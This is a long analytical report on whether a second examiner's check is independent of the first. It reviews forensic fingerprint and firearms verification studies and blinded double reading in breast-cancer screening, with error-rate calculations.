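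The fingerprint tests can't rule out rare look-alikes that mislead many people. Suppose one non-matching pair in 300 misleads half of all examiners. Those pairs would add 0.17 percentage points to the false positive rate, which is about the entire rate found in either test. Two blinded examiners would both wrongly identify such a pair a quarter of the time. The newer test used 151 non-matching pairs, according to To and Cuellar (2026) in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, and the first used 224, for a total of 375. A random draw of 375 pairs would still have a 29% chance of including no such look-alike.

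### The bullet test of 2023

Collaborative Testing Services (CTS) sells proficiency tests, which laboratories use to check their staff's competence. Its test 23-5262, from 2023, included items of this kind. Participants received three bullets fired from a suspect's pistol and four representing crime-scene evidence, and had to decide which of the four came from that pistol. None did, because three came from a second pistol of the same model and the fourth came from a different type of gun that leaves visibly different marks.

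A committee of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE, 2024) investigated the results. Of the 280 participants, 57, 51 and 53 falsely identified the three bullets from the second pistol, for a total of 161 of 840 answers, or 19.2%. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, put the usual error rate on CTS firearms tests at 1% or less. Only one participant (0.4%) falsely identified the bullet from the different type of gun. Since the same people judged all four bullets, the difference must come from the bullets.

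If two people judge separately and each has a 1% chance of making a false identification, both will make it in 1 of 10,000 cases. If each has a 19.2% chance, both will make it in 3.7% of cases, or about 1 in 27. A 19-fold increase in the individual error rate therefore raises the rate of shared errors almost 370-fold.

Suppose a tenth of a laboratory's non-matching comparisons are as hard as those three bullets, and the rest have the usual 1% error rate. A single examiner then makes a false identification in 2.8% of comparisons, and 68% of these errors come from the hard tenth. Two blinded examiners make the same false identification in 0.38% of comparisons, and 98% of these errors come from the hard tenth.

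The 3.7% figure is probably too low for two examiners in the same laboratory, partly because each participant received a different set of bullets, and the sets varied. One AFTE committee member bought two sets and judged that only one contained bullets that could support definite conclusions. Two colleagues who share a misleading set are more likely to both err than two participants with different sets.

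The second reason is that laboratories choose verifiers from their own staff. About 9% of US participants made at least one false identification, compared with 51% of those elsewhere. Two participants picked at random would both make at least one false identification 4.8% of the time. If the second is always picked from the same group as the first, US or non-US, this rises to 8.5%, even if their errors are otherwise independent. AFTE's data don't show whether training, laboratory policy or something else explains the gap, but colleagues are likely to share all of these.

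The committee found no sign that anyone had swapped samples, but the bullets from the suspect's pistol carried poor marks and were hard to match even to each other. Examiners' beliefs about the test added to the difficulty. Fifteen people who answered AFTE's survey admitted to a false identification, and for each of the three bullets, about a third or more of those who got it wrong said they had assumed that the test must contain a match. Others believed that they couldn't or shouldn't answer "inconclusive". Two reviewers can each hold such a belief without ever talking to each other, so blinding does not remove it. A bank's reviewers might similarly assume that a system with a good reputation rarely raises a wrong flag.

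Some participants also hadn't worked alone. Eleven of the 15 said their laboratories verify proficiency-test answers, and two examiners told the committee that a colleague who knew their conclusions had agreed with them. The 19.2% therefore includes some answers that a colleague had already checked and agreed with.

### How far the rates can be trusted

Most participants in the black-box studies volunteered. The FBI Laboratory and Noblis (2023) issued an open call for the newer fingerprint test. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) received 256 expressions of interest, but only 173 examiners took part in the demanding work. People who doubt their own skill may be less likely to volunteer, which would make the measured error rates too low.

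Participants also know that they are being tested. Ulery and colleagues note that this could make them try harder to reach conclusions, or make them more or less cautious than in casework, so it is hard to tell whether the rates are too high or too low. In the CTS test, knowing they were being tested seems to have pushed some people towards false identifications. The test may also have been unrepresentative because CTS made it too hard. In Collaborative Testing Services' *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024), the company's president writes that it was harder than intended.

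How to count inconclusive answers is more disputed. Some forensic scientists say "inconclusive" can never be an error because it makes no claim about the source. Others would leave inconclusive answers out of the calculation. Scurich and Albright point out that, judged only against the truth, every inconclusive answer in the CTS test was wrong, since none of the bullets came from the suspect's pistol. CTS accepted both exclusion and inconclusive as correct, and nearly half of the answers on the three hard bullets were inconclusive. Without those answers, the false identification rate rises from 19% to 37%, and two examiners who both gave definite answers would share the error 14% of the time instead of 3.7%.

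Whether to count inconclusive answers matters just as much when the error rate looks low. Monson and colleagues' participants falsely identified 0.7% of non-matching bullets, but they were inconclusive on 65%. Among definite answers alone, the rate is 2.0%. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute part of the variation between fingerprint examiners to their different thresholds. An examiner who often answers "inconclusive" rarely repeats a colleague's false identification, but also settles fewer cases. If examiners face more pressure to decide in casework than in a test, two of them may share more errors than the studies suggest.

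*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) argues that the whole firearms literature has flaws in its design and statistics. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate. But they object that the evidence comes from a handful of studies in which examiners followed no standard method, so nobody can say which method produced the accuracy.

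A bank or a breast-screening programme can't use these error rates, because they depend on the items as well as the people. They may not even apply to a different set of items in the same field. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) had 49 firearms examiners make 3,156 comparisons. The rates varied so much with the bullet, the gun and the examiner that the researchers advise against using the overall rates to summarise the study.

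## Studies comparing blind and open verification in forensic laboratories

Examiners in the black-box tests never saw a colleague's answer. *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications* (Wortman, 2018) reports that in most laboratories, the verifier can see all of the first examiner's work, including the conclusion. Few researchers have measured how seeing that work affects the verifier's answer, and their results are mixed.

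### Disagreement in Dutch firearms casework

In *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020) compared blind and open review of real cases by Dutch firearms examiners. The examiners judged how strongly the marks on bullets or cartridge cases supported a particular answer about the gun, and the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion only in open review. Examiners disagreed about 42.3% of conclusions in blind review and 12.5% in open review, according to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services.

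The second examiner disagrees with the first on 42.3% of conclusions when blind and 12.5% when not, so the odds of disagreement are about five times larger under blinding. The open procedure produces about 30 fewer disagreements per 100 conclusions, and those 30 conclusions never reach arbitration.

Some of the disagreements in the 42.3% are probably mild. Two examiners who both think that one gun fired two bullets can still differ on how strong the evidence is, and a yes-or-no decision would hide that difference. If blind reviewers received harder cases, that could also explain part of the gap between the procedures, but only an extreme imbalance would explain all of it. If examiners disagreed on 60% of hard comparisons and 10% of easy ones, whether or not they knew the first conclusion, about 65% of the blind cases and only 5% of the open ones would have to be hard. Knowing the first conclusion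 very likely made second examiners agree more often.

### Why casework doesn't show which procedure is more accurate

Nobody knows for certain which gun fired the bullets in a real case, so the Dutch data can't show whether the extra agreement made the conclusions more or less accurate. If a laboratory had 30 fewer disagreements after switching from blind to open verification, its disagreement rate would be the same whether knowing the first examiner's conclusion had kept the second examiner from making 30 mistakes or had led the second examiner to go along with 30 mistakes by the first.

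Real laboratories presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of the 30 disputes is between one right and one wrong conclusion. Let f be the share in which the first examiner is right, and a the share that arbitration would settle correctly. Open verification leaves the first conclusion standing, so it gets 30f right. Blind verification sends the disputes to arbitration, which gets 30a right. Blinding therefore improves accuracy only if a is greater than f.

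When the two examiners are equally skilled, f is about one half, so arbitration only has to be right more than half the time. When an expert goes first and a recent trainee verifies, f might be 0.8, and a laboratory with mediocre arbitration could make its results worse by blinding the trainee.

The FBI Laboratory adopted blind verification for fingerprints, documents, firearms and trace evidence after a wrongful fingerprint identification in 2004. Suchma (2011) describes that change from inside the bureau in *The Scientific Process of Blind Verification*, and likewise holds that the presence of bias "does not relate directly to error" and that scientists should ask whether the new procedure has improved outcomes. The Dutch figures are good evidence of influence, but they don't show whether blind verification improves outcomes.

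### When the first examiner is senior

According to Scurich and Albright, knowing the first examiner's conclusion had a larger effect in the Dutch casework when that examiner had higher status than the second, such as permission to testify in court. When the two disagreed, the odds that a proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher if it came from the higher-status examiner. If one of the two proposals was always adopted unchanged, the higher-status examiner would have prevailed about 61% of the time. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services describes status as a large influence on the outcome of discussions.

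Deferring to senior examiners would be reasonable if they were right more often, but the evidence on that is mixed. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested 109 American fingerprint examiners on prints from known people. Examiners with more experience made fewer false identifications, but certified examiners did about as well as uncertified ones. A junior examiner may therefore have some reason to defer to a colleague's experience, but less reason to defer to a colleague's certification.

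Blinding the verifier does not stop rank from influencing the discussion that follows, because by then each examiner knows who holds which view. In the extreme case, where the first examiner is always the senior one and always wins the discussion, the laboratory pays for a second full examination and reports what it would have reported anyway. The conversation between the two examiners that OSAC recommends as the first step after a conflict is therefore a weak point in an otherwise blind procedure. If they cannot agree, a third examiner who works blind is less exposed to the influence of rank, provided that nobody reveals who gave which answer.

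### Experts who became more cautious

If verifiers mostly agree with whatever they read, they should agree more often when the first examiner is more impressive. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested this with 43 fingerprint specialists. They all judged the same six pairs, each made up of a mark and a print from a known finger.

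- Fifteen specialists saw only the images.
- Twelve also received a worksheet with a conclusion for every pair, which the researchers attributed to a competent examiner.
- Sixteen received a worksheet that supposedly recorded the opinions of an internationally recognised expert in an actual case, together with a copy of an official agency report.

The researchers later gave the same three versions to 86 medical students with no training in fingerprints.

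The earlier conclusions made the specialists less willing to declare a match. Specialists who received a worksheet gave fewer definite conclusions than the control group, and fewer wrong ones. The students fit the theory of verification bias much better, since they tended to adopt wrong suggestions. Langenburg and colleagues counted 4 errors by specialists exposed to the suggestions and 46 by students. There were twice as many students as specialists, so the students' error rate per judgement was roughly four to six times as high.

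This result complicates the claim that verifiers simply agree with an earlier conclusion. Knowing that conclusion can lead a verifier to demand either more or less evidence before reaching their own. A more cautious verifier repeats fewer false identifications but also confirms fewer correct ones. Their answer is still not statistically independent, because it depends partly on the earlier conclusion and not only on the two prints.

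There are good reasons to doubt that examiners show the same caution in routine casework. Specialists who receive a famous expert's conclusions in an experiment may well suspect a trap. They also didn't have to tell the expert he was wrong or work with him afterwards. The Dutch examiners, who were reviewing real cases for colleagues, agreed more often. The experiment also used only six comparisons, so one unusual pair could account for much of the effect. It shows that trained people can resist a suggested answer, but provides little evidence of how often they do so when checking a colleague's everyday work.

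### Open verification with known answers

In the Miami-Dade study, unlike in the Dutch casework, the researchers knew who had made each print. In the first two phases, examiners compared marks with finger and palm prints from three people at a time. In the third phase, the researchers sent some of these identifications to other examiners and told them which finger or palm the first examiner had chosen. The verifier could agree, disagree or answer "inconclusive". A second group received an identification that one verifier had already supported, and had to verify it again.

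| What the verifier knew | Correct identifications confirmed | Wrong identifications confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier conclusion | 487 of 517 (94.2%) | 0 of 15 |
| Two earlier conclusions | 178 of 244 (73.0%) | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |

Across the two groups, these verifiers confirmed 3 of 100 wrong identifications and firmly rejected 91, so they were not signing everything. This is the best available evidence for open verification.

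However, the study had no blind group, so it isn't evidence that open verification is as good as blind verification. Pacheco and colleagues describe the first group as working under unbiased conditions, but its members also knew the first conclusion. The study also doesn't show that a second endorsement made verifiers more likely to confirm an error. If the true rate of repeated errors were 3.5% in both groups, the first group would still have had a 59% chance of confirming none of its 15 errors.

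The kind of error matters more. Of the 42 false identifications that the Miami-Dade examiners made in the first two phases, 35 looked like clerical slips, such as choosing the right person but writing down the wrong hand. *Latent Print Examiner Accuracy During Comparison Training Exercises* (Wertheim, Langenburg and Moenssens, 2006) reports an even larger share of clerical errors, at 59 of the 61 wrong identifications by examiners with more than a year's experience. In a follow-up, 16 independent reviewers verified none of the errors. A clerical slip is about the easiest error to catch, because the verifier looks at the named finger and sees a completely different pattern. The dangerous errors are look-alikes that have already persuaded one trained person. Only seven of the Miami-Dade errors, on four marks, seemed to be real misjudgements.

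The researchers also gave some examiners their own earlier false identifications to verify, presented like any other conclusion. The examiners confirmed 5 of 16. They had already been convinced by these errors or missed them once, so the result hints at how verifiers might handle more persuasive errors.

The fall in confirmed correct identifications, from 94.2% to 73.0%, resembles Langenburg's result. Verifiers answered "inconclusive" about 21% of the time when they saw two conclusions and 3% when they saw one. Pacheco and colleagues suspect that the extra conclusion influenced the verifiers. However, the two groups judged different marks, and the panel's average ratings of those marks differed slightly, so the marks may explain part of the fall.

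### When the first conclusion helps the second examiner

Another result from Miami-Dade supports the more charitable explanation for the missing Dutch disagreements. In 87 cases where an examiner had wrongly excluded the true source, the researchers gave the mark back to the same examiner and presented the correct finger or palm as an identification to verify. The examiners then made the correct identification 64 times (74%) and repeated the exclusion only 6 times. In the retest by Ulery and colleagues, where examiners saw the same pairs again without a hint, only 47 of 226 wrong exclusions (21%) became correct identifications.

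The comparison overstates how much the hint helps. The Miami-Dade examiners initially had to search the hands of three people, and some had probably never looked closely at the right spot, while Ulery's examiners judged a single pair each time. Still, an earlier conclusion clearly can carry useful information as well as bias, and some of the agreement it produces will be correct.

A laboratory can pass on much of this information without revealing the conclusion. It can ask a verifier to compare the mark with the right index finger, which directs attention to the same place as saying that a colleague identified that finger as the source. As with any blind verification, this works only if the laboratory also sends verifiers comparisons that ended in exclusion.

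### The US Army laboratory's trial

For six months, the latent print branch of the United States Army Criminal Investigation Laboratory blindly verified every comparison conclusion in its casework, including exclusions. The verifier received only the marks and the known prints that the first examiner had compared with them, but could ask about matters relevant to the comparison, such as the surface that carried the mark. The laboratory withheld the first examiner's annotations and conclusion, as well as whether the known prints belonged to, say, the victim.

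The Army's procedure also withheld whether the known prints came from a database search. An examiner who hears that the computer returned a candidate has effectively received an AI flag, so the procedure guarded against both copying a colleague and deferring to the machine. A trial of this kind can't separate the two effects, but an organisation that wants fewer shared errors may not need to.

After each verification, the two examiners compared conclusions, and the branch resolved and recorded any conflict. Wortman set out to compare the rate of conflicting conclusions and the time taken under blind and ordinary verification, and also noted how colleagues dealt with each other. These measures are suited to assessing the burden of blind verification, but they can't show whether it improves accuracy because, as in the Netherlands, the correct conclusions in live casework aren't known.

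The value of blinding depends heavily on the missing information, which is how many of the extra disagreements lead to the correction of a real error. Suppose, hypothetically, that blinding adds half an hour to each verification and raises the number of disagreements by 30 per 100 conclusions, as it did in the Dutch casework. For every 100 conclusions, the laboratory then spends 50 extra hours to get 30 extra disagreements, not counting the time for arbitration. If half of them lead to the correction of a real error, each correction takes a little over three hours, which is very little time by the standards of criminal justice. If only one in 30 does, a correction takes 50 hours, and a laboratory with a backlog might save more people from harm by spending the time elsewhere.

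### Whether to abandon open verification

Scurich and Albright think laboratories should stop using open verification now. They see no legitimate reason for a verifier to know the first conclusion. They call the practice "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it suggests several people reached the same answer independently. They also want forensic scientists to stop using the phrase "independent verification", which they consider a misleading hedge.

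Their example comes from the 2023 bullet test. One participant who made a false identification told the AFTE committee that a qualified colleague had verified the conclusions "independently, but not blinded". The colleague had agreed without further discussion. This is weak evidence that open verification causes errors, because about one answer in five on the three hard bullets was a false identification, so a colleague who had never heard the first conclusion would also have made the mistake fairly often. The example supports the point about appearances much better. A reader of that file would have seen a conclusion that a second qualified examiner had independently verified, and could not have known how little the second examiner's agreement added.

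Scurich makes the case again in *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. It mentions a prominent firearms examiner who testified in 2023 that in more than 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. Even at the 12.5% disagreement rate of the Dutch open procedure, the chance of 35 conclusions in a row without a disagreement is below 1%. He may have seen none partly because American examiners choose between broader categories than the Dutch do, or because colleagues settle their differences in conversation before anyone writes them down. If they do settle them this way, the record of agreement is even less informative to a court, because it leaves out disagreements that occurred.

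OSAC is more cautious. Its 2025 call for research says that nobody has yet published a complete, well-designed study of the costs and benefits of blind and open verification in fingerprint work (the Dutch study concerned firearms), and that it is unclear whether blinding gives more accurate results. It mentions one attempt, by Grilli, Heinrich and Black in 2021, which remained unpublished and did not answer all of OSAC's questions. OSAC admits that its documents recommend blind verification in several situations without supporting data, which is one reason they say laboratories "should" do this rather than "shall". Better data might justify the stronger word. OSAC gives the research a medium priority.

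OSAC and Scurich and Albright are closer on the evidence than their tone suggests. Scurich and Albright also want urgent research into whether verification works at all, even when it is blind. The two sides differ about what laboratories should do in the meantime. Scurich and Albright think that verification by someone who knows the first examiner's conclusion should not count as a check until someone demonstrates its value. OSAC wants to know what blind verification achieves before requiring it, since the procedure is expensive.

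Practitioners also make a positive case for open review. *Verification phase of ACE-V*, from the Chesapeake Bay Division of the International Association for Identification (CBDIAI), describes a verifier who repeats the whole examination without assuming that the first examiner was right, and who can treat it as an adversarial experiment by trying to invalidate the identification. An open verifier with access to the notes can also inspect the first examiner's reasoning. If the first examiner marked a scratch as a ridge ending, or explained away a difference as distortion, the verifier can see that in the notes. A blind verifier who mistakes the same scratch for a ridge ending will agree with the first examiner, and the reasoning will go unexamined.

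The specialists in Langenburg's experiment and the verifiers at Miami-Dade show that people can work in this critical spirit. But the practitioners are describing an attitude, and a laboratory can't check whether a verifier has it. The Dutch examiners were also professionals, and they disagreed far less once they knew their colleague's view. Neither the Langenburg nor the Miami-Dade experiment tested the benefit of inspecting a colleague's reasoning, because Langenburg and colleagues gave verifiers only conclusions, and Pacheco and colleagues gave them only a conclusion and the finger it referred to. The main benefit that defenders claim for open review is therefore as unproven as the accuracy of blind review.

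On present evidence, Scurich and Albright are right that open checks shouldn't be called independent, whether or not an organisation keeps using them, but their claim about accuracy goes somewhat beyond the data. The argument from f and a favours blinding when the two examiners are about equally skilled and someone else settles their disputes competently. A blind verifier can still benefit from a colleague's notes by reading them after recording a conclusion.

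### What a better study would need

A decisive study would randomly assign cases whose answers the researchers know to blind or open verification in a working laboratory. Laboratories can add such cases to their casework as seeded cases, test items that staff take for real ones. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, by Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, describes 21 cartridge-case tests that the Dutch police created in 2015 and 2016 and submitted to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as real cases. The institute's examiners drew 53 conclusions. Houston's forensic laboratory put seeded firearms cases through its normal process, in which a second examiner verifies every comparison. *Blind testing in firearms* reports no unsatisfactory results in 51 cases, although examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons where the truth was a definite yes or no.

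Such programmes test the whole process, and they produce too few errors to allow a comparison of blind and open verification. Researchers would need about 140 wrong identifications in each group to distinguish reliably between verifiers who repeat 5% of them and verifiers who repeat 15%. If first examiners make wrong identifications in 1% of non-matching comparisons, collecting those 280 errors would take about 28,000 such comparisons, all seeded.

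Researchers would do better to write the wrong conclusions themselves, as Langenburg and colleagues could, and attach them to close look-alikes, since clerical slips are too easy to catch. The files would have to look like the work of a real colleague with a real rank, or the test would again measure how people behave when they expect a trick. Some laboratory managers will dislike deceiving their staff. The test would also need a reliable way to withdraw every planted conclusion before it reached an investigator.

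## Breast-screening records with and without a blinded second reader

Researchers can study blinding in breast screening without planting errors, because they can often find out later whether a woman had cancer. In much of Europe, two readers examine every woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). If both miss a cancer, it will often cause symptoms or show up at a later screening. Researchers can therefore compare both readers' decisions with outcomes for hundreds of thousands of women.

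Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A recall is a false positive if the tests find no cancer. An interval cancer is one that is diagnosed after a clear result but before the next screening. A programme's sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that it finds at screening. Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so not every one is a reader's mistake. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later cancer could see it on only 20 to 25% of the earlier mammograms.

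Blinding the second reader changes how often the two readers disagree, so its effect on women depends on what the programme does with disagreements. Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) describe three systems in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*. In England, a recall that both readers want usually goes ahead, and disagreements go to arbitration. In Sweden and Norway, a consensus meeting also reviews the recalls that both readers want. What the readers know about each other's opinions also varies, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, which tests AI as a first reader.

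### Blinding in 43 English centres

The largest comparison, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), used the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. The centres' software could either show the second reader the first reader's opinion or replace it with the word "Entered". The second reader was blinded in this way for 34.2% of the women.

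The records came from a randomised trial of reading order, not of blinding. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues had some second readers go through each batch of mammograms in reverse, so that the two readers would not be tired when they reached the same women's images. Reversing the order changed neither the number of cancers found nor the rate of disagreement, so shared fatigue probably causes few of the errors that both readers make in breast screening.

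| | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| First reader recalls | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader disagrees with a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity, with three years of follow-up | 82.4% | 82.6% |

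When the first reader recalled a woman, the second was more likely to agree if they could see the first decision. When the first reader did not recall her, blinding made no apparent difference. Cooper and colleagues estimate that, in such cases, the second reader recalled 2.33% of women at their first screening when blinded and 2.32% when not. The English readers seem to have been influenced by a colleague's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision against recall. One possible reason is that first readers pass about 95% of women, so second readers learn little from seeing that a colleague found nothing wrong.

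Cooper and colleagues trace the term "alliterative bias" to a 1967 monograph on radiology errors, where Smith called it "alliterative error". Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, also lists it as "satisfaction of report".

A second reader who copies a recall keeps the case out of arbitration. Where the second reader was not blinded, first readers recalled 53.5 women per 1,000. If second readers had disputed 38.6% of these recalls instead of 33.0%, three more women per 1,000 would have gone to arbitration. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026), which studied blinded readings from the same trial, gives figures that imply arbitrators dismissed up to 77% of disputed recalls. At that upper figure, about two of the three women would have avoided further tests. The actual recall rates also differed by two women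 per 1,000, at 4.16% without blinding and 3.96% with it.

The programme recalled 3.5 healthy women for each cancer it found when the second reader was blinded, compared with 3.9 when the reader was not. If blinding caused the whole difference in recalls, it spared about two women per 1,000 a recall without measurably reducing the number of cancers found, as the small difference in that number could easily be chance.

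### Whether the blinded centres were different

In the records, 23 centres hardly ever blinded the second reader, 14 nearly always did, and only six did a mixture. The comparison is therefore mostly between centres with different staff, and nobody assigned the centres to blinding at random.

First readers are a useful comparison because they decide before the second reader does. They still recalled 0.26 percentage points fewer women where the second reader was blinded. The gap among second readers was 0.45 points, so more than half of it also appears among readers who had no earlier decision to copy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that centres with blinding may have had more experienced readers or served different women. First readers might also behave differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision.

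The six mixed centres, with 179,573 women, gave similar results. The odds of a recall were about 12% lower when the second reader was blinded. Differences between centres are therefore a less likely explanation, but readers chose the blinding setting themselves, and those who chose blinding may have been more careful anyway.

The evidence that second readers copied first readers is stronger than the evidence that blinding improved the results. If readers at the blinded centres had just been more reluctant to recall women, they should also have recalled fewer of those the first reader had passed, but they did not. Also, when first readers recall fewer women, the cases they recall should be clearer, so second readers should agree more often, not less. The higher share of correct recalls is harder to attribute to blinding, because stricter readers alone could produce it.

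### A Dutch region that recalled on every disagreement

Between 2009 and 2011, a screening region in the south of the Netherlands switched between blinded and open reading every month. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded*, report 44,491 blinded and 42,996 open readings. Using both procedures in the same region avoids most of the confounding in the English data. The region recalled any woman whom either reader wanted to recall, without arbitration.

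Fewer cancers were missed with blinded reading. According to Cooper and colleagues, who review the study, sensitivity was 83% with blinded reading and 76% with open reading, and there were 1.5 interval cancers per 1,000 women rather than 2.1. Blinded reading led to about four more recalls per 1,000, most of them false positives. Weber and colleagues found that biopsies on women who turned out not to have cancer also increased. Per 1,000 women screened, these rose from 1.4 to 2.6 when guided by ultrasound and from 4.7 to 5.9 when guided by X-ray, in total four extra biopsies for each interval cancer avoided.

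One reader's vote was enough for a recall, so second readers could raise the recall rate only by recalling women whom the first reader had passed. Unless first readers also changed their behaviour, second readers who could see the first result must have been less willing to recall those women. English readers showed no such effect, perhaps because the rule for disagreements was different. A Dutch reader who disagreed with a clear result sent the woman to hospital on one person's judgement, whereas an English reader only sent her to arbitration.

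The Dutch researchers later asked a third reader to decide the disputed cases. With this arbitration, sensitivity would have been 76% for blinded reading and 73% for open reading. Of the remaining recalls, 31% would have been correct with blinding and 27.5% without. Arbitration would have removed many false positives, but also most of the sensitivity gained by blinding. The third reader knew the decisions would not affect any patient, so arbitration in practice might turn out differently.

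Martiniussen and colleagues studied real consensus meetings in Norway, following 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. In 23% of the cancers found at screening, only one radiologist had marked anything suspicious, so the woman's recall depended on the meeting. The meetings dismissed 75% of disputed cases. They dismissed 30,242 cases in total, including some that both readers had marked. Most of these dismissals were right, but 117 of the cases became interval cancers. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal as when neither reader had marked anything.

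The meetings also dismissed 23% of the cases that both readers had marked. Many of these were probably weak suspicions, since under the Norwegian scale even "probably benign" findings go to the meeting. Still, the meeting reviews a woman's case even if the second reader has copied the first reader's mark.

Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding the second reader in any programme that arbitrates disagreements. Earlier European guidelines also recommended blinding, but the version current when Cooper and colleagues wrote recommended it only for research studies.

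### What a blinded second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured what the second reader contributed to 99,013 screenings in the same part of the Netherlands. All the readings were blinded, and women were again recalled whenever the two readers disagreed.

| | First reader | Added by the second reader |
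|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| Healthy women recalled | 2,312 | 530 |
| Recalls that were correct | 21.0% | 13.4% |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%, with 6.5 healthy women recalled per extra cancer. For the first reader, 3.8 healthy women were recalled per cancer found. The second reader's additional recalls were unsurprisingly less often correct, because the first reader had already recalled most of the obvious cancers.

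Some of the extra cancers may also be less important to find. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were of the least aggressive grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some tumours of this grade would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to treatment she does not need.

The figure of 82 could overstate how much a second reader adds. Coolen and colleagues note that radiologists might read differently without a colleague as a safety net. If a first reader reads less carefully because someone else will also look, the second reader gets credit for cancers that a more careful first reader would have found.

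The two radiologists were not completely independent either. Blinding hid their opinions from each other, but both could see whether the mammographer, the technician who took the images, would have recalled the woman. They were like two bank reviewers who see the same machine score. The mammographer's opinion was sometimes valuable. If the mammographer wanted a recall and both radiologists did not, a supervising radiologist looked again. These reviews led to 22 more recalls, and six of those women had cancer.

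Arbitration improves the trade-off between cancers found and women recalled. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) reports on 805,206 women from the English trial. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%, but after arbitration the centres recalled 4.08%. Of the cancers found, 8.9% were detected only by the second reader. Two readers and an arbitrator therefore found more cancers than the first reader alone would have, while recalling 5,432 fewer women.

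### Reading after a senior colleague

In Scotland, the second reader starts out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 screenings by 11 readers, who formed 81 ordered pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.58, where 0 means two readers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 means they always agree.

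For four of the ten readers tested, agreement with the same partners differed depending on whether they read first or second. Reading order should not matter if the two people read independently. Agreement also tended to be lower the more years of experience the second reader had relative to the first (r = −0.395). Relative experience therefore accounts for about 16% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

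Pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration, about 9 fewer per 1,000 for each increase of 0.1 in kappa. de Vries and colleagues found no relation between a pair's agreement and its rate of recalls or cancers found. But the service detected 712 cancers, or about nine per pair, so even a large difference in skill would be hard to see. The study also left out interval cancers because each pair had too few to analyse.

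Kappa may have distorted the comparison somewhat. Quinn and colleagues argue that it is misleading when the share of women recalled varies, and in Scotland the pairs' recall rates ranged from 1.4% to 7.9%. But such distortion can't easily explain why it mattered which of the same two readers went first.

de Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers go second and see the first opinion, so that they learn from it. That may be good training, but a newcomer who follows the senior reader adds little to the decision. The programme could let the newcomer record an opinion first and see the senior reader's afterwards.

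A programme could also pair readers by their past error rates. Gommers and colleagues simulated this with a statistical model fitted to screening data from three countries. Pairing readers who recall many healthy women with those who recall few did not significantly increase the number of cancers found. Pairing readers with similar false positive rates did slightly better than random pairing. In England, it lowered the share of healthy women whom at least one reader wanted to recall from 5.76% to 5.51%.

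The model gives each mammogram a single difficulty for all readers, so it can't show the benefit of pairing readers who find different mammograms hard.

### Errors that blinded readers still share

Quinn and colleagues studied 401,682 women in England whose second reader was recorded as blinded. They separated women who had cancer by the next screening from those with no known cancer, so the error correlation ρ can be calculated for false positives.

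Among 309,818 women without known cancer who had attended screening before, the first reader wrongly recalled 3.1% and the second 2.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have wanted to recall about 261 of these women, but both wanted to recall 4,924. (The published table prints 4,492, but its totals add up only with 4,924.) The blinded second reader repeated 52% of the first reader's false recalls, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.53. Among women at their first screening, who had no earlier images for comparison, the second reader repeated 60%, and ρ was 0.59.

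These values are far higher than the 0.11 to 0.15 for wrong exclusions by fingerprint and footwear examiners. They are slightly above what the nuclear handbook calls high dependence, although neither reader was supposed to know the other's decision. The most likely cause is that both readers find the same images difficult, such as those where a harmless lump looks like a tumour. Recalling a woman with such a lump may even be the right decision given the image, and only later tests can show that she is healthy.

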